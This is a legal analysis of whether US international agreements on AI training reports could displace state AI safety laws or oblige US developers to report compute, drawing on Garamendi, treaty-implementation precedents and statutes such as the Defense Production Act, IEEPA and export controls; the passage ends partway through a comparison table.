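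Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices John Paul Stevens, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. She accepted that agreements settling claims can displace state law, but pointed out that in the earlier cases the Court had enforced the agreements' express terms. None of the agreements with Germany, Austria and France mentioned state disclosure laws. The majority relied instead on letters and testimony from individual officials, which the Court had never before treated as enough to displace state law. She also doubted that California was obstructing a system that worked well, since the commission had resolved only 797 of 77,000 claims by November 2001. She would have displaced state law only where the President "has spoken clearly to the issue at hand."

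Ramasastry (2003), in *A Recent Supreme Court Ruling Gives the Wrong Answer*, found Ginsburg's dissent far more persuasive. The text of the German agreement also supports the dissent, because the US government would hardly have needed to promise its best efforts with the states if the agreement already overrode their laws. But the majority opinion is still the law and is the best precedent a developer could cite against a state disclosure act.

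### Lower courts and Medellín

Some lower courts read *Garamendi* broadly. In 2010 the federal appeals court for New York heard a claim by an heir of Holocaust survivors against Generali, an Italian insurer. Although the United States had no agreement with Italy on these claims, the court held that the executive's policy of sending them to the international commission displaced the state laws the heir relied on.

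Ramsey, Elsner and Eubanks (2010), in *Brief Amici Curiae of Professors of Constitutional Law and Foreign Relations Law*, asked the Supreme Court to review the 2010 Generali decision. They argued that it contradicted *Medellín*. In that case, the Bush administration cited *Garamendi* to defend its memorandum to the Texas courts, but the Court rejected the comparison because *Garamendi* involved executive agreements and the memorandum did not rest on one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Generali case, so the 2010 decision remains precedent in New York's federal courts.

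The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a different approach and relied on field preemption. In *Von Saher v. Norton Simon Museum* (2010), it struck down a California law that gave owners of art looted in the Holocaust extra time to sue museums. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012), eleven judges unanimously struck down a law that let Californians sue over insurance policies of Armenian Genocide victims. According to Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit Embraces Foreign Affairs Field Preemption* (2012), that law did not clearly conflict with any federal law, though the government had long avoided formally recognizing the genocide so as not to offend Turkey. Under the court's test, as quoted by Courthouse News, field preemption is rare but may apply when a state takes up a foreign policy matter and cannot credibly claim to be dealing with a subject states have traditionally handled.

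A later ruling in *Von Saher* helps the states. After California's law written for Holocaust claims failed, the owner's heir went back to court under the state's general rules on stolen property. In 2014 the same appeals court rejected the foreign affairs objection, holding that her claims did not conflict with federal policy. She lost in 2018 on another ground.

Climate disputes have gone a similar way. In 2006 a federal trial court in California let carmakers argue that the state's limits on greenhouse gases from cars undercut the President's climate diplomacy. Breedon (2007) argued that the ruling clearly overextended *Garamendi* and warned that other courts were prone to the same mistake. The trial court later ruled for the state. In 2020 another federal judge in California rejected the first Trump administration's claim that the state's carbon market, linked with Quebec's, interfered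 with foreign policy. States have done better when they regulate conduct that affects their own residents than when they pass judgment on events abroad.

### State AI laws in 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties to publish safety information and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 and any state law that requires outside audits of developers raise the same legal questions.

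These laws have a stronger defense under *Garamendi* than the insurance law had. California is home to several of the largest developers, and it regulates models they are building and selling now. States have traditionally protected their residents from dangerous products. A developer would reply that the acts single out a few companies in an industry at the center of US-China diplomacy, and that a state's power over safety should not let it set terms for that diplomacy. That argument would be stronger if a state enforced its act against a Chinese developer.

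SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of the state's. A federal confidentiality rule would therefore often be compatible with the state law and would not displace it.

### What an agreement would have to contain

The wording of an AI agreement would matter more in a conflict with state law than in a dispute over whether the agreement imposes duties on a firm, because the President could go quite far in displacing state law with an express clause.

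| Contents of the agreement | Likely effect on a state disclosure or audit law |
| --- | --- |
| Reports to the federal government replace state reports | Best case for displacement by a sole agreement, if the President had power to make it |
| Confidential or voluntary reporting, with no mention of states | Depends on how far the state law undercuts the scheme, as in *Garamendi* |
| Developers report to a federal agency | Little or none, since a developer can file both reports |
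| Any of these, in a statute that expressly displaces state law | Displacement by an ordinary act of Congress |

If a state required developers to publish figures on large training runs that the US and China had agreed to exchange in confidence, China might refuse to continue the exchange, and a court could find the same kind of conflict as in *Garamendi*. SB 53 would probably survive because it does not require developers to publish the compute used in each run. State requirements for outside audits are more likely to create a conflict. If the two governments had agreed on a single inspection body, a state that required separate audits could expose material that the agreement kept secret.

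The condition in the first row of the table matters because Souter spoke of *valid* agreements, in a case about claims settlement. On the narrower reading of *Medellín*, the claims cases apply only to claims settlement, so even a clear clause in a sole agreement on AI would not displace SB 53.

Winning such a case would not give the federal government any reports. In *Garamendi*, the agreements relieved insurers of a duty, and the federal government imposed no duty in its place. If an AI agreement displaced SB 53 and no federal statute required reports, a developer could have fewer legal duties to disclose than before the agreement.

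### Could a nonbinding understanding do it?

A nonbinding text probably does not displace state law, because it is evidence of the President's policy, and on either reading of *Medellín* a policy alone is not enough. The developer's best counterargument is that *Garamendi* relied partly on officials' statements. That argument would be strongest against New York's RAISE Act, because the Generali decision binds federal trial courts in that state. But both cases concerned Holocaust claims, on which the federal government had a developed policy, with agreements with other countries and a working commission. The US-China understandings of 2026 have produced nothing so detailed, and a judge would have trouble finding anything in them that a state law contradicts.

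A developer in California could argue field preemption, which requires no executive agreement or federal policy. But it would have to show that the state had no real claim to be exercising a traditional responsibility, which would be difficult for safety rules that apply to companies based in the state.

### What federal efforts have relied on

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, and none of its main attempts has rested on an international agreement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The legislative framework,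 which the White House published in March, is a set of proposals to Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the President nor the Commission has the power to do this. His argument about the executive order is strong, because an order can direct federal lawyers and some federal spending but cannot repeal a state statute. The Commission's theory is harder to dismiss, because federal regulations that Congress has authorized can displace state law. But a policy statement has much less legal force than a regulation, and no court had ruled on the theory by late November.

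Pressure from lawsuits and the White House has so far limited state AI laws more than court rulings have. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a narrower law before any court ruled. In Utah, a bill on safety plans and incident reports cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly legislating on AI despite the President's warning.

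Congress could displace these laws by statute, but it has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a June 2026 House draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In July two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand.

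This record would make a *Garamendi* argument harder. Souter treated Congress's failure to pass bills like California's as some support for preempting the state's law. On AI, Congress has declined to pass what the President wants. Defeated proposals are weak evidence, as they were in 2003, but a state defending its law would certainly cite the 99 to 1 vote.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may advance her version without her Republican co-author. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), none of the three panelists, a state legislator, an industry representative and Butler, predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. States can also rely on general laws. In October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their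 own state's courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these as consumer protection cases. An executive agreement on training runs would have very little chance of stopping them, because consumer protection is a traditional state responsibility and the suits do not concern reports between governments.

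## How earlier agreements came to make US firms report

The US government has several times promised other governments information that only private companies had. To keep those promises, it has required chemical plants, nuclear suppliers and banks to file reports, and has allowed technology companies to give customers' data to foreign police. Each time it relied on a statute. Sometimes the statute already existed when the government made its promise, but in other cases the executive had to ask Congress for one afterwards, which took years.

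### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty in the US sense. Many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons, so the member governments agreed to declare the private plants that handle them and to admit inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States signed in January 1993 and ratified on April 25, 1997, four days before the Convention took effect.

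At that point US companies had no duty to declare anything, because the Convention leaves each government to impose rules on its own industry. Congress gave the executive that power in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which became law on October 21, 1998. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration wrote the detailed rules, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which appeared on December 30, 1999. Companies had until March 30, 2000, to file their first declarations.

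The US declarations had been due in July 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, so the United States was in technical violation for more than two years. Part of the delay arose because Congress first attached the implementing act to a bill on sanctions over missile sales to Iran, which President Clinton vetoed in June 1998. Congress then passed the act inside a large spending law. The OPCW had to move some of the inspections it had planned in the United States for 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented it.

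Some US companies faced inspections during those years, but only abroad. By May 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries, including at foreign subsidiaries of US companies, according to *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (the export office's later name). No US plant broke US law by failing to report before the rules appeared.

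The duty to declare depends on quantity:

- *Schedule 1*, the most dangerous chemicals, which have few peaceful uses: production of more than 100 grams a year in total.
- *Schedule 2*, which have some commercial uses: production, processing or consumption above a limit that runs from one kilogram to one metric ton, depending on the chemical.
- *Schedule 3*, which industry makes in bulk: production of more than 30 metric tons a year.
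- *Other organic chemicals* that a weapons maker could produce with similar equipment: generally more than 200 metric tons a year.

The AI equivalent is a compute threshold like the one in California's SB 53. Plants that handle scheduled chemicals must also declare what they expect to do the following year, much as a developer might have to report a large training run before starting it.

Routine inspections cover declared plants above certain quantities, while another member country can request a "challenge" inspection of any site in the United States if it suspects a violation. For a routine inspection, US officials try to notify the company in writing within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. Commerce Department staff escort the inspectors and help the company cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. If the owner refuses entry, the Department seeks a warrant.

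Companies seem to have found the Chemical Weapons Convention's declarations and inspections manageable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) reported 67 inspections by February 2006, at an average cost to the company of about $24,000, 55 percent less than the Bureau had predicted in 1999. The Bureau was reviewing its own program, but the cost figures came from the companies. More than 640 plant sites had to file declarations, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that a Commerce Department witness had told Congress to expect.

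The U.S. Code sets separate penalties for obstructing inspections and for failing to keep or file records. As Congress enacted them, the civil fines were up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction and up to $5,000 for each record violation, and a person who knowingly broke either rule could go to prison for up to a year. The State Department's rules for imposing the civil fines, the eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, were still in force in August 2026.

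The Act also lets officials require only the reports they reasonably need to give the OPCW, and the Convention lets the OPCW ask only for the minimum it needs. So the Convention affects companies' duties by limiting what the government can demand under the Act.

Congress left some of the Convention's trade rules to other laws. The Commerce Department relied on IEEPA to block imports of certain chemicals from countries outside the Convention. It did not use emergency powers to collect production figures from plants inside the United States.

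The Supreme Court has read another part of the 1998 Act narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the Act's ban on chemical weapons against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's door handles. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime, and avoided deciding how far Congress can legislate to carry out a treaty. Reporting rules for an industry are easier to defend under Congress's power to regulate commerce.

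### Nuclear suppliers and researchers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its older agreements mainly cover the material itself. Under the Additional Protocol, which the United States signed in June 1998, governments also report related activities, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of specialized equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material.

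The Senate consented to the Protocol in March 2004, but the government did not ratify it right away. Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006, as part of a law on nuclear trade with India. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008) on October 31 of that year, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a parallel rule for companies that hold nuclear licenses in December. The Protocol entered into force for the United States on January 6, 2009.

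Companies had about a month to file their first reports. A Bureau of Industry and Security release gave the deadline as November 30, 2008, a Sunday, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* gives December 1.

The first reports came more than ten years after signature, but the delay did not put the United States in breach, because the Protocol did not yet bind it. With the chemical treaty, the government had ratified first and sought the power to collect declarations afterwards. Waiting to ratify is legally safer, but it meant that for a decade the IAEA received none of the information the Protocol was supposed to produce.

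The Protocol is also a useful precedent for rules on reporting research. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies to report all publicly funded research on the nuclear fuel cycle, but privately funded research only if it concerned enriching uranium or reprocessing nuclear fuel or waste. Negotiators on AI could similarly seek broad reporting of government-funded work and limit private reporting to the work that worries governments most.

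After its first report, a company files by January 31 each year and can use a short form if its activities have not changed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the IAEA does not systematically verify the reports, but it can ask for clarification and seek access to a site to resolve a question. Congress set civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation and prison terms of up to five years for knowing violations, a heavier criminal penalty than the one for chemical plants.

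### Banks and foreign depositors

The bank reports are the closest precedent for an AI agreement, because the government wanted the information largely to trade it. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on certain payments from the United States unless they reported accounts held by Americans to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Many foreign banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy laws, so the Treasury Department needed help from their governments, which wanted similar information from US banks.

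US banks did not report most of the interest they paid to foreign depositors, because the United States does not tax it. The exception was interest paid to Canadian residents, which banks had reported since the 1990s under a rule that supported a tax agreement with Canada.

Treasury extended this to other countries in the IRS's *Guidance on Reporting Interest Paid to Nonresident Aliens* (2012). Some commenters objected that it had no authority to do so. Treasury pointed to section 6049 of the tax code, which requires payers to report interest but exempts this kind "except to the extent otherwise provided in regulations". Congress had let Treasury narrow the exemption by regulation, so Treasury didn't have to stretch an old statute.

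The rule covers interest of $10 or more paid from January 1, 2013, to residents of countries that have a tax information agreement with the United States. Treasury keeps a list of the countries, and banks use the version in force at the end of the previous year. If Treasury signs an executive agreement with a new country and adds it to the list, US banks must therefore start reporting on that country's residents. The agreement only triggers this duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation. Congress could write an AI law the same way, requiring reports whenever the President has made an agreement that meets stated conditions.

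Treasury also separated collecting the reports from sharing them. When the rule came out, the IRS sent this information automatically only to Canada. The tax code allows sharing only under an agreement, and before adding another country the IRS would review that country's confidentiality laws and its willingness to send information back. The US government could likewise collect training reports from US developers before deciding whether China's protections were good enough to send them there.

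### What Florida Bankers decided

The Florida and Texas bankers' associations, which together represented more than 800 banks, sued in 2013. They argued that the IRS had misjudged the economics and that foreign customers would withdraw their deposits. In *Florida Bankers Association v. United States Department of Treasury* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the rule. The judge accepted that other countries would have little reason to send the United States information if it sent them nothing. He also thought that only a tax evader would have a reason to move money, and that banks already had most of the software they needed.

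The appeals court threw out that judgment in 2015 without deciding whether the rule was lawful. Kavanaugh (2015), writing for two of the three judges in *Florida Bankers Association v. United States Department of the Treasury*, held that the associations had sued too early. The Anti-Injunction Act bars suits to stop the government from collecting a tax, and the tax code treats the penalty for a missing bank report as a tax. A bank could instead refuse to report, pay the penalty and then sue for a refund. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016 (Alston & Bird, *Enjoining Regulations*, 2016).

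The rule stayed in force, but no appeals court has endorsed it. Kavanaugh's reasoning about timing has probably not survived. Another appeals court followed it in *CIC Servs., LLC v. Internal Revenue Serv*, a dispute over reports on certain insurance arrangements, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2021. The Court reasoned that the company was challenging the reporting rule itself, which imposed costs separate from any penalty. AI developers would be unlikely to face this timing obstacle anyway, unless Congress put the penalty for a missing training report in the tax code.

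### What the FATCA agreements promised

Treasury signed the first FATCA agreement with Britain in September 2012, five months after issuing the bank rule. Under the reciprocal version of these agreements, the United States sends its partner the interest data that US banks already report and some other income data. US banks do not have to report foreign customers' account balances, although foreign banks must report Americans' balances. To close that gap, the United States promised only to pursue new regulations and to "advocate" legislation for equal exchange, which Congress did not pass.

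Treasury made the FATCA agreements as executive agreements, and some tax scholars doubt that it had the authority to do so. Senator Rand Paul and several Americans with ties abroad challenged the agreements in court, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because none of them had shown an injury that would let them sue. US banks would gain little from proving that Treasury lacked authority, because their duty to report rests on section 6049 and on a list that also includes countries with ordinary tax treaties.

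### Technology companies and foreign police

Foreign police investigating a crime in their own country often need messages held by a US company. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars US providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to a foreign government, even if that government's courts order them to. The police therefore had to ask the US Justice Department, which then went to a US judge, and this often took many months.

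Congress offered another route in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which it passed inside a spending law. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, can certify that a foreign government protects privacy and civil liberties well enough. The executive can then conclude an agreement with it, but Congress fixed many of the terms in advance:

- Foreign orders must concern serious crime, and must identify a specific person, account or device.
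- The foreign government may not target Americans or anyone located in the United States.
- A judge or other independent authority in the foreign country must be able to review the orders.
- The agreement may not require companies to be able to decrypt data.
- The foreign government must give the United States reciprocal access and submit to periodic reviews.

The executive must notify Congress, which then has 180 days to block the agreement by joint resolution. Because the President could veto that resolution, Congress's main control is the conditions it set in 2018.

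An agreement that meets these conditions lifts the ban on disclosure but does not order any company to disclose. Under the statute, any obligation to produce data must come solely from the foreign country's law. Once the agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022, three years after it was signed, a US provider could lawfully answer a British wiretap order. If the provider refused, Britain would have to rely on its own law to compel it. British authorities made more than 20,000 requests under the agreement in its first two years, according to the Justice Department. An agreement with Australia took effect in January 2024.

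The CLOUD Act does directly require a US provider that receives a valid US warrant to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. This applies whether or not the United States has an agreement with a foreign government.

This method would do less for AI reporting. A developer is generally free to reveal how much compute it used, so lifting a ban would rarely allow a report that it could not already make. The method could help if a report contained technical details covered by export controls, or if a US confidentiality law stopped the developer from answering a foreign regulator.

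### The four cases compared

| Case and form of agreement | Source of the duty | Signature to first report | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: treaty | 1998 implementing act and Commerce rules | About 7 years | Fines, prosecution, warrants |
| Additional Protocol: treaty | 2006 implementing act and agency rules | About 10½ years | Fines, prosecution |
| FATCA: executive agreements, alongside older tax agreements | Section 6049 of the tax code and the 2012 rule | About 18 months from the first agreement, with Britain | Penalty for each missing report |
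| CLOUD Act: congressional-executive agreements | Foreign law only; the US statute lifts a ban | No regular reports; first orders possible after 3 years (Britain) | Foreign authorities, under their own law |

Agencies moved fairly quickly once they had authority. Chemical companies had three months from publication of the rules to their first deadline, and nuclear companies had one month. Banks had almost two years because the rule covered interest from 2013 and, as Mondaq's *IRS Issues Final Regulations Requiring Reporting of Deposit Interest* explains, their reports were due the following year. For the chemical and nuclear agreements, most of the delay came from waiting for the Senate and Congress to act. Congress passed the implementing acts for both, as well as FATCA and the CLOUD Act, inside larger bills on other subjects. An AI reporting law might also need to be part of a larger bill.

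None of these duties came from a sole executive agreement, and there appears to be no case in which such an agreement alone made a US company report to the government. The United States has made several agreements with the European Union about airline passenger records, but airlines flying to the United States must give the government those records because of a law Congress passed in 2001.

No court has ruled that a President could never make firms report under an international agreement without legislation, but the chemical weapons case is fairly strong evidence of how the executive has understood its own power. The treaty was ratified, the US had missed a deadline and other governments were complaining, but Clinton still waited for Congress to act before requiring US chemical companies to file declarations. A developer resisting a reporting order based only on an executive agreement could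 cite that decision to wait.

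## Statutes that could carry a compute or training report

A President who has promised another government reports on AI training may not need a new statute to get them. If an existing statute lets an agency demand the information, the agency can require the reports by rule, as the Treasury Department did for bank interest.

Three statutes could plausibly support a compute or training report. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President collect information from US industry for national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him investigate transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive technology and examine exporters' records. The government has so far used only the Defense Production Act to demand reports on training runs inside the United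 States.

### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes the Act's best-known powers, which let the President make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work and pay them to expand production. Section 705 supports those powers by letting the President require any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to supply information, file reports and keep records. Officials may also inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony.

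The information has to be "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act, but the President has discretion to decide what meets that standard. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure no agency already has adequate data. The Commerce Department regularly uses the section to survey particular industries, and companies that receive a survey must answer it.

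Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A court can also order a person to obey a subpoena and hold them in contempt if they don't. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but executives would take the risk of prison or contempt more seriously.

If a company asks for confidential treatment, Section 705 also bars officials from disclosing its information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Commerce could therefore collect a developer's training figures, but it could not send them to Beijing without that determination. The President might reason that China would otherwise send nothing in return, and a judge would probably be reluctant to overrule him.

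The harder problem is the purpose of the reports. Keeping a promise to a foreign government is not obviously part of administering a statute about American industry, so the government would need a defense reason, such as finding out which companies can build models that the armed forces might need. A developer could argue that this reason was a pretext and quote the agreement as evidence. The government's case would be stronger if Commerce had started collecting the reports before anyone signed an agreement.

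### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not one of them. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the Act has lapsed at least twice in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

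The Defense Production Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for the stopgap spending bill, would extend it to December 11. President Trump later signed the stopgap, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents public utilities. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration announced after September that it would use the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production. Section 705 therefore seems to be in force in early December 2026, but it would expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

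The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. As of August, the bill had no Senate companion.

If the Act lapses, the government could argue that it can still demand reports, because section 705 gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause ends section 705 along with most of the provisions around it, so a developer would argue that the two extra years end with it. Neither side could be confident of winning. An agreement meant to last ten years would be safer if it relied on a statute that doesn't need renewing.

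### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

President Biden applied section 705 to AI in an executive order of October 30, 2023. Companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or showed an intent to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected them from theft;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on);
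- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order set temporary thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data) and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster.

Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and on September 11 of that year proposed a permanent rule. It would have covered US companies and anyone located in the United States who was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

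- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

A company would have had to notify the Department every quarter, by the fifteenth of January, April, July and October. The Department would then have sent it questions on the same subjects as the order. The company would have had thirty days to answer these and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company that reported once and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

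Commerce expected no more than about fifteen companies to cross the thresholds and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. It argued that the government needed to know which companies were building these models, and whether the models were safe and reliable, because it might rely on them for defense. Commerce did not mention exchanging the answers with other governments.

The main legal doubt about the proposal concerned its open-ended schedule. Officials usually survey an industry once, to assess a particular supply problem. Quarterly reports with no end date look more like ordinary regulation of an industry. But the text of section 705 helps the government, because it expressly allows the President to require reports by regulation and does not limit him to a single request.

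No court settled the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told officials to review what agencies had done under it. Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule, which appears to have gone no further. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705. A later President could sign a similar order and start from the 2024 text, the closest thing to a ready-made rule for an agreement on training reports. Sharing the reports abroad would still require a further rule or determination.

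### IEEPA and the foreign interest

IEEPA's reporting power is even more explicit. When the President uses the statute, he may require any person to keep a full record of a covered transaction and to "furnish under oath" complete information about it, before, during or after the transaction. He may also require that person's contracts, letters and other papers. Willful violations carry up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties, which require no proof of intent, can reach twice the value of the transaction.

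Before using these powers, the President must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The President must renew the emergency every year, but renewals are routine, and some emergencies have lasted for decades.

IEEPA's main limit for AI is that the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule under IEEPA has required US investors to report certain deals with Chinese companies that develop AI systems using more than 10^23 operations, and has banned many deals above 10^25. These thresholds apply to the Chinese companies' training runs.

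Commerce proposed a similar use of IEEPA in January 2024. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A foreign customer's contract for US servers is clearly a transaction with a foreign interest, so this was a fairly safe reading of the statute.

IEEPA's text fits a US developer training its own model in its own US data center much less well. The government might rely on the interest of foreign shareholders, since Treasury defines an "interest" as one of any nature, direct or indirect, and courts have usually accepted broad definitions in sanctions cases. But a shareholder does not own a company's servers or models. If a small foreign stake were enough, the President could use IEEPA to demand records from almost any large US company about almost anything, and a court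 would probably want clearer statutory language before accepting that.

IEEPA also has an exemption that bars the President from using the statute to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, such as publications, films and artworks, in any format. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

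A developer might argue that a model's weights and outputs are exempt informational materials, so a duty to report sending them abroad indirectly regulates their export. The government would reply that weights work more like machinery than like a film, and that the exemption does not cover some exports controlled for security reasons. It could add that reporting an export does not prevent it. No court appears to have decided whether weights are informational materials. The exemption matters less to a report on compute alone, which concerns the use of chips.

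IEEPA could therefore support an agreement under which each government reports what the other country's companies do in its territory. It would probably be sufficient if the United States promised to tell China about large training runs by Chinese customers in US data centers, but it is a poor basis for reports on American developers' own work.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act does not expire and does not depend on a declared emergency. It lets Commerce require a license to export listed goods, software or technology, or to transfer them between foreign countries. Commerce can also "require, inspect, and obtain" records and other information from anyone subject to the Act. The maximum criminal penalties for willful violations are the same as under IEEPA.

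Under the Act, Commerce can require a license to send advanced chips abroad and can make the exporter report where they went. It can also control the export of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export, but training a model in Texas with staff who may lawfully see the technology does not. The power to inspect records exists to enforce the Act, so it would not easily support a general duty to report domestic training runs.

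Commerce can also attach reporting conditions to a license, which a company accepts in order to get the license.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest use of the Act is much closer to regulating compute itself. Chinese companies had been getting computing power by renting advanced chips in data centers outside China. On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this. The rule took effect on November 19, with comments open until January.

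Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send covered chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already in place if the data center later starts providing such a service. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license is also required when someone uses remote access to train models for these companies.

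The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At roughly 10^15 operations per second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore covers far less computing power than the 2024 proposal on training reports.

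The rule gets information from companies in two ways:

- Suppliers have to find out who a foreign data center's customers are and who controls them, and Commerce expects them to keep records of the checks. A data center's refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, with an exception for companies that have their headquarters in the United States. The exception comes with a reporting duty. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as falling on the exporter, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the US-headquartered recipients must report monthly.

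On either reading, the government can now collect regular reports on where American companies put advanced chips in those five countries. An agreement on compute could use these reports without a new statute, but they cover hardware abroad and contain little information about what anyone trains on it.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The Act covers exports of items, and the Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the rule appears to expand the Bureau's authority. It also notes that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The government's best defense is that the rule regulates chips, since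 the license depends on what someone does with a chip after export. Commerce has long restricted certain uses of exported goods.

| Statute | Connection a report needs | Reach over a US developer's own training in the US | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Administering the Act, for national defense | Good, and Commerce has used it this way | Expires unless Congress renews it |
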